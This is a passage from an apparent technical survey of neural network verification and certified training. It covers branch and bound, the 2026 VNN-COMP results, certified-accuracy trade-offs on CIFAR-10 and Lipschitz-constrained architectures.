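The theorem is deterministic, but applying it involves chance because nobody can compute $p$ exactly. The engineer runs $f$ on many noisy copies of $x$ and calculates a lower limit for $p$ that is correct with, say, 99.9% confidence. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a lower limit of 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. For a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, this radius covers changing every number by up to about 0.02.

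The 99.9% is the confidence in the certificate for this $x$, not the share of inputs within the radius that are safe. If the lower limit for $p$ is correct, $g$ gives the same answer on all of those inputs, including any that an attacker picks. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the random samples were misleading and the certificate is wrong. An engineer who certifies 10,000 images this way should expect up to about ten false certificates.

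The guarantee also applies only to $g$. A tiny change to the input may still change the answer of $f$, so a deployed system has to use $g$. It can only approximate $g$ by running $f$ on many noisy copies of each input, which makes every answer slower and adds a small chance that the system returns a different class from $g$ or abstains because the vote is too close.

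## Settling the cases that bounds leave open

Linear bounds showed that $y \le 3$ in the two-ReLU example, which leaves the true property $y \le 2.5$ unproved. A complete verifier then splits the problem into cases. Once the sign of a ReLU's input is fixed, the ReLU is a linear function, either zero or the input itself, and needs no relaxation.

The ReLU inputs are $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of $z_1$:

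- If $z_1 \le 0$, the first ReLU outputs 0, so $y = \text{ReLU}(z_2) \le 2$. This case needs no further work.
- If $z_1 \ge 0$, then $y = z_1 + \text{ReLU}(z_2)$. The upper line for the second ReLU gives $y \le z_1 + z_2/2 + 1 = \tfrac{3}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + 1$, which can still reach 3. The verifier therefore splits on $z_2$ as well:
  - If $z_2 \le 0$, then $y = x_1 + x_2 \le 2$.
  - If $z_2 \ge 0$, then $y = z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1 \le 2$.

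The three cases cover every input, and the bound in each is 2, so the property holds. Two ReLUs have four combinations of signs, but the verifier checked only three cases because the first case needed no second split. On larger networks, complete verification is practical only when most branches end early this way.

### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Reluplex, the 2017 tool of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that may temporarily disagree, then repairs the mismatches one at a time by changing one of the two variables. It splits a ReLU into cases only when repeated repairs fail. On the ACAS Xu networks, the original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each combination of network and property.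 Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 combinations within that limit, often in a few seconds each, though on much faster hardware.

Mixed-integer programming hands the splitting to a general-purpose solver. For each undecided ReLU with input $z$ in $[l, u]$ and output $\hat z$, the engineer adds a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$\hat z \ge 0, \quad \hat z \ge z, \quad \hat z \le u\,a, \quad \hat z \le z - l\,(1 - a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

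The constraints force $\hat z = z$ when $a = 1$ and $\hat z = 0$ when $a = 0$. If $a could take any value between 0 and 1, they would describe exactly the triangle relaxation. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the solver's running time grew exponentially with the number of these 0-or-1 variables. Tight limits $l$ and $u$ help because a ReLU needs no such variable when the limits settle the sign of its input. The strongest current verifier, α,β-CROWN, still uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, after computing the limits with α-CROWN.

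### Branch and bound

Most leading tools now use branch and bound, which combines splitting with the fast bounds of the last section:

1. The tool bounds the output over the whole input set and stops if this proves the property.
2. Otherwise, it picks an undecided ReLU and creates two subproblems, one for each sign of the ReLU's input.
3. It bounds each subproblem, discards those in which the property is proved, and splits the rest again.
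4. It reports a proof when no subproblems remain, a counterexample if it finds one, and "unknown" if time runs out first.

If the input to every ReLU in a subproblem has a fixed sign, the network is linear there, and a linear program can find the exact answer. With unlimited time and exact arithmetic, the process must therefore end in a proof or a counterexample.

Verification tools use rules of thumb to choose which ReLU to split, usually by estimating which split would improve the bound most. When a network has few inputs, as ACAS Xu does, a tool may instead halve the range of one input, which can narrow the limits on many ReLUs at once. This works poorly for image networks, which have thousands of inputs.

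Tools also search for counterexamples, typically by following the network's gradient towards a violation. Li and colleagues search by solving an optimisation problem that represents each ReLU exactly. They write its input as $z = p - q$, where $p$ and $q$ are non-negative and $pq = 0$, so that $p$ is the ReLU's output. Any solution corresponds to a real run of the network. Failing to find a violation does not prove that the property holds, because the solver can get stuck at a local optimum. However, the best solution found bounds the worst-case output from one side, and the relaxation bounds it from the other. When the two bounds are close, the engineer learns how large the safety margin is as well as whether the property holds.

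### Getting more out of each split

In the example, fixing the signs was enough. In general, the tool should also use the fact that each subproblem covers only part of the input set. Ordinary CROWN doesn't do this, because its last step maximises a linear function over the whole box. A linear program would take the split into account, but solving one for every subproblem is slow.

β-CROWN, published in 2021, adds the split to the bound itself. If $L(x)$ is a linear upper bound on the output and the subproblem requires $z(x) \le 0$, then for any $\beta \ge 0$,

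$$L(x) \;\le\; L(x) - \beta\, z(x)$$

throughout the subproblem, because the subtracted term is never positive. The tool maximises the right-hand side over the whole box and adjusts $\beta$ to make the result as small as possible.

Suppose the tool needs an upper bound on $x_1$ in the part of the square where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both at most 0. Ignoring the splits gives 1. Setting $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for each split gives $x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) = 0$, which is the exact bound. Every non-negative $\beta$ gives a sound bound, as every slope does in α-CROWN. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that avoiding linear programs lets a graphics processor bound thousands of subproblems together.

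What a tool learns in one branch can also save work in others. Suppose it proves that no counterexample has ReLUs 4 and 17 active and ReLU 9 inactive. With $a_i = 1$ for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, every counterexample must then satisfy

$$a_4 + a_{17} + (1 - a_9) \le 2.$$

This is a cutting plane, an inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any counterexample. A method called BICCOS derives such inequalities from finished branches and uses them to tighten the bounds elsewhere. NeuralSAT, another verifier, stores the same kind of fact in the form of a logical rule called a learned conflict, a technique borrowed from solvers for true-or-false formulas. If ReLUs 4 and 17 are active in a later branch, the rule forces ReLU 9 to be active too. Short conflicts are the most useful because they rule out more sign patterns. A conflict with three signs rules out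 an eighth of all patterns, while one with ten rules out about a thousandth.

Verifiers can also save time by skipping bounds that would probably fail. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that bounds nearly always improve with each split along a branch. The bound never got worse on at least 97% of branches in four of the five networks they studied, and on 72% in the fifth. Their method therefore makes several splits before computing each bound, increasing the number each time until a bound succeeds. It then searches backwards for the earliest point at which a bound would have succeeded, because a proof there covers all the cases below it. Across 500 problems, the method cut average running time by 17% to 30%.

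### Why the number of cases can explode

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. With $k$ undecided ReLUs there can be $2^k$ cases, about a million for $k = 20$ and about $10^{90}$ for the 300 ReLUs of one ACAS Xu network. Many sign patterns are impossible, especially when the network has few inputs. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU changes sign along a line, and 20 lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions. Proving a case before splitting all its undecided ReLUs reduces the number further. Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for their five networks.

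No known method avoids the explosion on every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For this clause, add the unit

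$$\text{ReLU}(r - p - q),$$

which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true.

Fractional inputs would break this, because setting every input to ½ makes this clause unit 0. A second output therefore sums $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ over all the inputs $x$. Each term is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Now consider the property that no input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A counterexample is exactly an assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would thus solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Verification is no harder than that class, because given the sign of every ReLU's input in a counterexample,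 we can confirm that a counterexample exists by solving a linear program.

NP-completeness doesn't establish how slow the worst case must be. Computer scientists relied instead on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes time exponential in $n$. The translation from 3-SAT uses one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so the hypothesis implied that verification takes time exponential in the number of ReLUs in the worst case. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a proof accepted by the Lean proof checker, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$.

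Lower bounds for verification that assumed the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported. Verification is still NP-complete, since the proof of that never used the hypothesis, and it is still unknown whether any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. The new algorithm also doesn't directly make verifiers faster. Translating a network into 3-SAT requires variables for all the arithmetic on its weights, so the formula can have far more variables than the network has ReLUs.

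### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP tests the tools on existing networks. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, which ran on cloud machines of equal cost. Each test instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, and an extended track had another 245 in six.

A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds about 94%. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and the others are scaled in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

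α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400 and settled 3,164 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created it in two months using the AI coding agent Claude Code. PyRAT, which is based on zonotopes, and NeuralSAT followed with 1,814 and 1,726. One entrant, SuperSimple, deliberately left out branch and bound and used only a search for counterexamples followed by CROWN and α-CROWN. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, so most of them needed more than those bounds.

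The penalty for wrong answers affected the ranking. NeuralSAT answered 89% of the instances correctly on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, but its 86 wrong answers reduced its score there to zero. Without the penalty, it would have overtaken PyRAT. Across the main track, NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. Agate gave 955, after a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, gave none.

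These counts include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and they miss some false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. For example, SobolBox samples the network's outputs and sometimes reports a property as proved when the sampled range looks safe. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, but the competition credited it with 204 proofs. Two benchmarks address the problem with instances whose answers are known in advance. One consists of 3-SAT formulas turned into networks, and the other contains counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary searches.

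The 2025 results depended even more on how the organisers checked answers. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) scored the tools twice, with and without a small allowance for rounding in counterexamples. Without the allowance, NNV led a benchmark of image classifiers, claiming proofs for 190 of 200 instances. With it, other tools' counterexamples contradicted 19 of those proofs, and NNV's score fell to zero. α,β-CROWN won under both rules and had no recorded wrong answers.

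### The networks that tools can handle

The table gives the number of instances that α,β-CROWN settled by proof or counterexample. The instances can change from year to year, so small differences between years mean little.

| Benchmark | Parameters | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
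| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 | 125 of 200 |
| Power-grid predictions | 4,000–680,000 | 68 of 69 | 63 of 69 |
| Traffic signs, with weights of +1 or −1 | about 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 images | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

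The clearest gain is on CIFAR-100. On traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples in both years but proved no properties. The competition reported by Kaulen and colleagues had 16 benchmarks in its main track, so its overall totals are not comparable with those of 2026.

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of its instances, some of which allow only one pixel to change. The transformers have only two or three layers, and the property allows each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range. They are harder because they multiply computed values together and use smooth functions, so fixing the signs of the ReLU inputs doesn't make them linear. α,β-CROWN has to split the ranges of those other functions too.

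ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had already removed most instances with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT's result could be a real advance, but the competition provides little evidence either way.

### When a verifier times out

A large number of undecided ReLUs is the most useful sign that a property will be hard to verify. Relusplitter, a program that generates test cases, makes verification harder by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs. Larger input sets and looser bounds in deep networks tend to leave more ReLUs undecided. A property that barely holds is also hard to verify, because even a small error in the relaxation prevents a proof.

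How often a verifier runs out of time also depends on the network's width and training. For a 2026 benchmark, researchers ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, using 10,000 images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Among the networks trained for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, 6.6% of runs timed out on the standard network and 14.3% on a wider version. Among those trained for changes of up to 8/255, about 1.3% timed out on both versions, but accuracy on unaltered images was 57% to 58%, compared with 84% to 85% for the networks trained for the smaller changes.

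An engineer facing a timeout should first run a longer search for counterexamples, which is often much cheaper than a proof. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN typically found counterexamples in one or two seconds, whereas many proofs took 20 to 60. If the search finds nothing, the next step depends on the network:

- With few inputs, divide the input set into smaller boxes and verify each one.
- With a small ReLU network, tighten the limits on every unit and try mixed-integer programming.
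- With a larger ReLU network, try a different rule for choosing splits, add cutting planes, or switch to another tool.
- If none of this works, prove the property on a smaller input set or retrain the network.

Shrinking the input set weakens the guarantee, so the engineer has to record which inputs the proof no longer covers.

### Several processors, and the distance to language models

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. α,β-CROWN normally keeps the weights and the coefficients of its bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of spreading them over two processors. Dividing both the weights and the coefficients cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes in their test. However, their version used interval bounds inside the divided layers, which loosened the final bounds by more than 700 on a network with six hidden layers.

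Their other method divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer just before using it. The bounds were identical to those from a single processor, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks. But the method did not reduce memory use during branch and bound. On one network, the weights took up about 1.5 megabytes and the adjustable slopes for thousands of subproblems took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Neither method is meant to make verification faster. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the slopes should be divided next, and they leave giving each processor its own share of the subproblems to future work.

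Current language models are far larger than this. Mistral's Large 4, released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. At four bytes each, its weights would fill more than 80 of the 48-gigabyte processors that Vorobyov and Ilyushin used, and the verifier would need additional memory for its bounds.

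The competition's sentence classifiers do little to narrow this gap, although they concern whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human or asking for medical advice. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into numbers, and the verified network has only 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. Each proof covers a box around the numbers for one sentence and a set of its rewordings. It does not cover Sentence-BERT, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

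## Training a network so that it can be verified, and what that costs

When a verifier keeps timing out, an engineer can change the network instead of the verifier. Certified training uses a verifier's bounds to find weights that make the network both accurate and easy to verify. The resulting networks are far easier to verify than ordinary ones but usually less accurate.

### The worst-case loss

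The error that a training program reduces is called the loss. For a classifier with two classes, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log(1 + e^{-m}),$$

where $m$ is the lead, the right class's score minus the other class's score. Ordinary training computes this loss on each example. If the network has to be right on every input within a distance $\delta$ of the example, the largest loss in that region has to be small, so the aim becomes

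$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the right class, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over examples.

Computing the inner maximum is as hard as verification. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes two ways to approximate it. Adversarial training searches the region for an input with a high loss and trains on that input. The search may miss the worst input, so this loss is a lower bound on the true maximum. Certified training computes the loss from the smallest lead that the bounds allow anywhere in the region, which gives an upper bound.

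Suppose the right class leads by 2 on the example itself. An attack finds a nearby input where it leads by 1, and interval arithmetic shows only that the lead never falls below −1. The corresponding losses are 0.13, 0.31 and 1.31, so the true worst-case loss lies between 0.31 and 1.31. If training raises the interval bound on the lead above 0, that bound proves local robustness for this example.

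A network can resist attacks even when a verifier cannot prove that it is robust. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At distance 2/255, their network withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41% of test images, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

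### What interval training does to the weights

Most certified training uses interval bound propagation. The two-ReLU example shows how it changes a network. Give $x_2$ an adjustable weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + w x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - w x_2).$$

The true maximum of $y$ is 2 for every such $w$, but the interval bound is $2(1 + w)$. Training to lower this bound shrinks $w$. At $w = 0.25$, intervals can prove that $y \le 2.5$, which they could not do at $w = 1$. At $w = 0$ the bound is exact, but the network ignores $x_2$, so accuracy falls if $x_2$ carried useful information. This is over-regularisation, in which training restricts the weights more than robustness requires because it reduces error in the bounds as well as a real weakness of the network.

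Intervals in an untrained deep network are very wide, so training programs start with a distance of zero and increase it gradually. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* how the original 2018 method did this over hundreds of passes through the data, while gradually shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the interval loss. Later researchers shortened the schedule with better starting weights and dropped the gradual shift between losses. When Kaulen and colleagues restored the shift, interval training improved.

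### Why looser bounds often train better

Melis and colleagues report that training on linear relaxations has consistently worked less well than training on intervals, even though linear bounds are tighter and so would be expected to restrict the weights less. One explanation is that tighter bounds change less smoothly with the weights. Interval bounds change continuously, but CROWN's rule of thumb sets the slope of a lower line to 0 or 1, depending on which of the ReLU's two limits is further from zero. A slight change in one weight can flip that choice and make the bound jump, so the gradient becomes a poor guide for training.

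Interval training also tightens its own bounds, as the example with $w$ shows, so their looseness on ordinary networks matters less.

CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output, is one exception. After careful tuning at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues used it to reach a standard accuracy (the share of unaltered test images classified correctly) of 76.33% and a certified accuracy of 60.94%, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for intervals alone. At 8/255 the two methods performed about equally. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) therefore claims only that tighter relaxations do not necessarily give better certified training.

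### Mixing attacks with bounds

The best current methods for ReLU networks combine the two approximations. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTL}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the losses of 0.31 and 1.31 in the earlier example give a combined loss of 0.41. SABR instead computes interval bounds on a small box around the input that the attack found. Both methods restrict the weights less than pure interval training does.

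These mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not guarantee the network's worst-case behavior. That guarantee comes from a sound verifier, which checks the network after training, usually with branch and bound.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose behaviour the new network learns to copy. De Palma's CC-Dist copies the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, copies the teacher's class probabilities and adds a small interval term. When Melis and colleagues lowered the weight of that term from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, standard accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the term was too weak to keep the network verifiable.

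### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

A standard residual network with ordinary training classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The table compares this figure with recent certified results and includes two kinds of classifier that do not rely on interval training. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combined adversarial training with randomised smoothing. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues trained SortNet, a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit, on millions of generated images as well as the real ones.

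| Distance | Method and network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training, residual network | about 95% | – |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT, seven-layer ReLU network (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist, seven-layer ReLU network (De Palma) | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| 2/255 | SABR, retuned, seven-layer ReLU network (Kaulen and colleagues) | 81.96% | 64.11% |
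| 2/255 | Smoothed 110-layer residual network (*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*) | 86.2% | 68.2%, with high probability |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT, seven-layer ReLU network (Melis and colleagues) | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist, seven-layer ReLU network (De Palma) | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| 8/255 | Intervals only, retuned, seven-layer ReLU network (Kaulen and colleagues) | 50.98% | 35.35% |
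| 8/255 | SortNet with generated images (Altstidl and colleagues) | 54.75% | 41.78% |

The smoothed classifier has the best figures at 2/255, although it is the oldest in the table. Its certificates are probabilistic, each answer requires many runs of the network, and the researchers picked it from a group that included models trained on extra images. The three ReLU results at 2/255 differ only slightly. De Palma's figures are averages over six training runs, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point on certified accuracy.

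Progress has been slow, especially at the larger distance. According to *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), the best certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. At 8/255, interval training had already reached 34.97% in 2021, less than a percentage point below AD-CERT.

Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the methods perform. Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings based on results on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their figures comparable. When they repeated the tuning at 2/255 on separate images, every method did worse.

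The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, AD-CERT has a standard accuracy of 99.25% and a certified accuracy of 98.53% for changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How much of the loss comes from present methods

Comparing the students with their teachers helps separate the accuracy lost to robustness from the accuracy lost to provability, because both have the same seven-layer architecture. Melis and colleagues trained one network with this architecture to copy a teacher on unaltered images only, and it reached a standard accuracy of 89.89%. This is a rough estimate of how accurate the architecture can be without a robustness requirement.

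At 2/255, the adversarially trained teachers of Melis and colleagues and of De Palma had standard accuracies of 88% to 89%, only one or two points lower. Their provable students scored another seven to nine points lower. At 8/255, the teachers lost roughly 12 to 16 points and the students another 20 to 23. Some of the students' additional loss may reflect a real gain in robustness, since attacks can miss counterexamples in the teachers. But much of it seems to come from the need for bounds that a verifier can handle.

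A better verifier would prove robustness for few additional images on the trained student networks, so most of the room for improvement is in training. AD-CERT's network at 2/255 withstood attacks on 68.39% of test images, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 65.08%, which left at most about three percentage points to prove.

Capacity accounts for some of the loss. A network with accurate interval bounds at a fixed distance may have to be very large (see the section on bounds). Kaulen and colleagues found that a wider version of the seven-layer network gave very strong results at 2/255, though some smaller networks were also among the best. The type of network also matters. At 8/255, SortNet reached 40.39% certified accuracy even without generated images, well above any ReLU network in the table, and De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this distance.

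Altstidl and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of one version of SortNet from 36.50% to 41.78% by adding ten million generated images to its training data. The image generator had learned only from CIFAR-10's training images, so the improvement is good evidence that training methods leave some of the information in those images unused.

### The loss that no method can avoid

A classifier must give up some accuracy or robustness when classes overlap. If two examples from different classes are at most $2\delta$ apart, some input lies within $\delta$ of both. The classifier can give only one answer for that input, so it can't be both correct and robust on both examples. The same problem arises when a blurred photograph could show either a cat or a dog.

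Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve the Bayes error:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1 - \max_k P(y = k \mid x)\,\big].$$

Zhang and Sun model the demand for robustness by spreading each example's label evenly over the region around it. They prove that doing so never reduces the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, whose distribution they knew exactly, the Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% when they spread the labels over a distance of 0.15. They calculated that certified accuracy could not exceed 85.72%, and their trained network reached 84.24%.

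For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the calculated cap is 67.49%. If this is right, AD-CERT is already within 2.5 points of the best possible result, but the figure is doubtful for several reasons.

Nobody knows the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, so Zhang and Sun estimated it by placing a smooth bump of probability around each known image. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and each class has only 5,000 training images, so the estimated overlap depends heavily on the width of the bumps.

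Their formula can also overstate the unavoidable error. For example, two equally common classes might lie on a line, one spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the other from 12.5 to 22.5, with robustness required at distance 1. A threshold at 11.25 classifies every example correctly and is at least 1.25 away from each, so the unavoidable error is zero. The formula spreads the classes by 1 twice, which makes them overlap between 10.5 and 12. It then counts as error all the probability that the first spreading placed in that interval, about 0.6%.

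Experiments also give reason to doubt the 67.49% cap. The smoothed classifier of 2019 had a certified accuracy of 68.2%, which is only slightly above the cap, and sampling error in the 10,000 test images could explain the difference. The adversarially trained teachers withstood attacks on 72% to 73% of images. The cap is meant to hold for every classifier, whether or not its robustness can be proved, so either the attacks missed counterexamples on about one image in twenty or the cap is too low.

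Zhang and Sun consider the objection that class overlap matters little because real datasets are well separated. They reply that photographs lose information and that people disagreed about the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. Such disagreement makes some error unavoidable, but it affects ordinary accuracy too, and they estimate the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 before spreading at about 5% or less. Most of the gap between 100% and 67.49% therefore comes from the spreading calculation. Class overlap does limit certified accuracy, and more so as the distance grows, but 67.49% is only a rough estimate of that limit.

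A weaker guarantee has a higher cap on accuracy. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers classifiers that may give a different answer on a small share of the inputs around each example. Setting that share at 10% reduced the loss of accuracy to about 5%. The weaker guarantee may be enough against random sensor noise, but an attacker needs to find only one input that the classifier gets wrong.

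### Constraints built into the architecture

Some network architectures guarantee a property for any weights, so nobody has to verify it after training. The property holds even on inputs far from any training example. But these networks can't represent any function that violates the property, and sometimes they can't represent useful functions that satisfy it either.

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The difference between two scores can then change at most twice as fast as the input, so the answer can't change if the input moves by less than half the margin, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines as the top score minus the next highest. Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that such a certificate takes only a single run of the network.

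For classification, the limit on steepness is harmless in principle, since halving all the scores doesn't change which is highest. The limit matters when the output is a physical quantity, because a controller with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can't raise its output by two units when its input rises by one.

Limiting how much each layer can amplify a change in its input can rule out functions that a limit on the whole network would allow. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. But a ReLU network usually computes it as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and the subtraction can double a change, which exceeds the per-layer limit. SortNet avoids this problem by sorting values inside each layer, since sorting never amplifies a change. The CIFAR-10 version in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) has six layers, with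 5,120 units in each hidden layer.

Lipschitz networks can also be very large. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by up to eight points over earlier Lipschitz networks. These results use Euclidean distance, so they cannot be compared with those in the table. A common benchmark is a Euclidean distance of 36/255. If every number in a CIFAR-10 image changes by the same amount, that distance allows each to change by only about 0.65/255.

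Engineers may want a braking controller to be monotone, so that braking force never falls as speed rises. A ReLU network with no negative weights guarantees this, because raising a layer's inputs can't lower its outputs. But such a network can't represent a force that rises and then levels off at the brakes' maximum, because sums and chains of ReLUs with no negative weights only bend upwards. Adding units of the form $-\text{ReLU}(-z)$, which bend downwards, solves this problem.

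A projection layer at the end of a network replaces any output outside an allowed set with the nearest point inside it. If steering must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, the layer turns 0.8 into 0.5. Proving that the output stays in the set requires checking only this layer, however large the rest of the network is. But during training, changing the raw output from 0.8 to 0.79 doesn't change the final output, so the training program gets no signal about how to improve the raw output. If the allowed set has a gap, as in "turn at least 3 degrees left or right", the final output jumps from one side to the other when the raw output crosses the middle.

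A projection layer also requires a specification of which outputs are allowed for each input. It could enforce ACAS Xu property 3 by changing the scores whenever the encounter lies within the specified ranges, but the advice just outside those ranges would not change. Projection doesn't help with local robustness, which compares outputs on different inputs instead of limiting each output separately. A constraint with little downside on a fixed task can have a larger one when a system has to learn while acting.

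### Choosing a distance and reading the trade-off

The distance should be based on the errors expected in use. If a camera's noise changes each pixel by at most two brightness levels out of 255, a certificate at 2/255 covers that noise. Moving to 8/255 as a precaution would lower AD-CERT's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 25 points. Neither distance covers fog or a tilted camera, which can change pixels by much more.

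For a chosen distance, each training method produces a range of networks, some more accurate and others more provable. Plotting standard accuracy against certified accuracy shows which networks can be discarded because another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The rest form the Pareto front. For example, Kaulen and colleagues found one SABR network with 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy, and one MTL-IBP network with 79.87% and 64.54%. Choosing the second means giving up about two points of standard accuracy to gain less than half a point of certified accuracy, which few applications would justify.

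The curve also depends on the verifier. An earlier MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy of 63.24% with branch and bound but only 51.35% with fast linear bounds. This difference matters for a system that has to check each new input while running, since it can't wait minutes for branch and bound. Long time limits help little when comparing networks offline. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image without changing the fronts, and the total verification time for SABR at 2/255 fell from 1,585 to 227 hours.

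A network that gives the same answer to every input is the extreme case of the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, such a network has 10% standard accuracy and 10% certified accuracy at every distance. During training, a loss stuck near $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ and scores that hardly vary between images suggest that a network is heading this way. Networks that are not constant can also have a small gap between standard and certified accuracy. One early group of networks had 64.1% standard accuracy and 63.6% certified accuracy at 2/255, far above the 10% a constant network would get.

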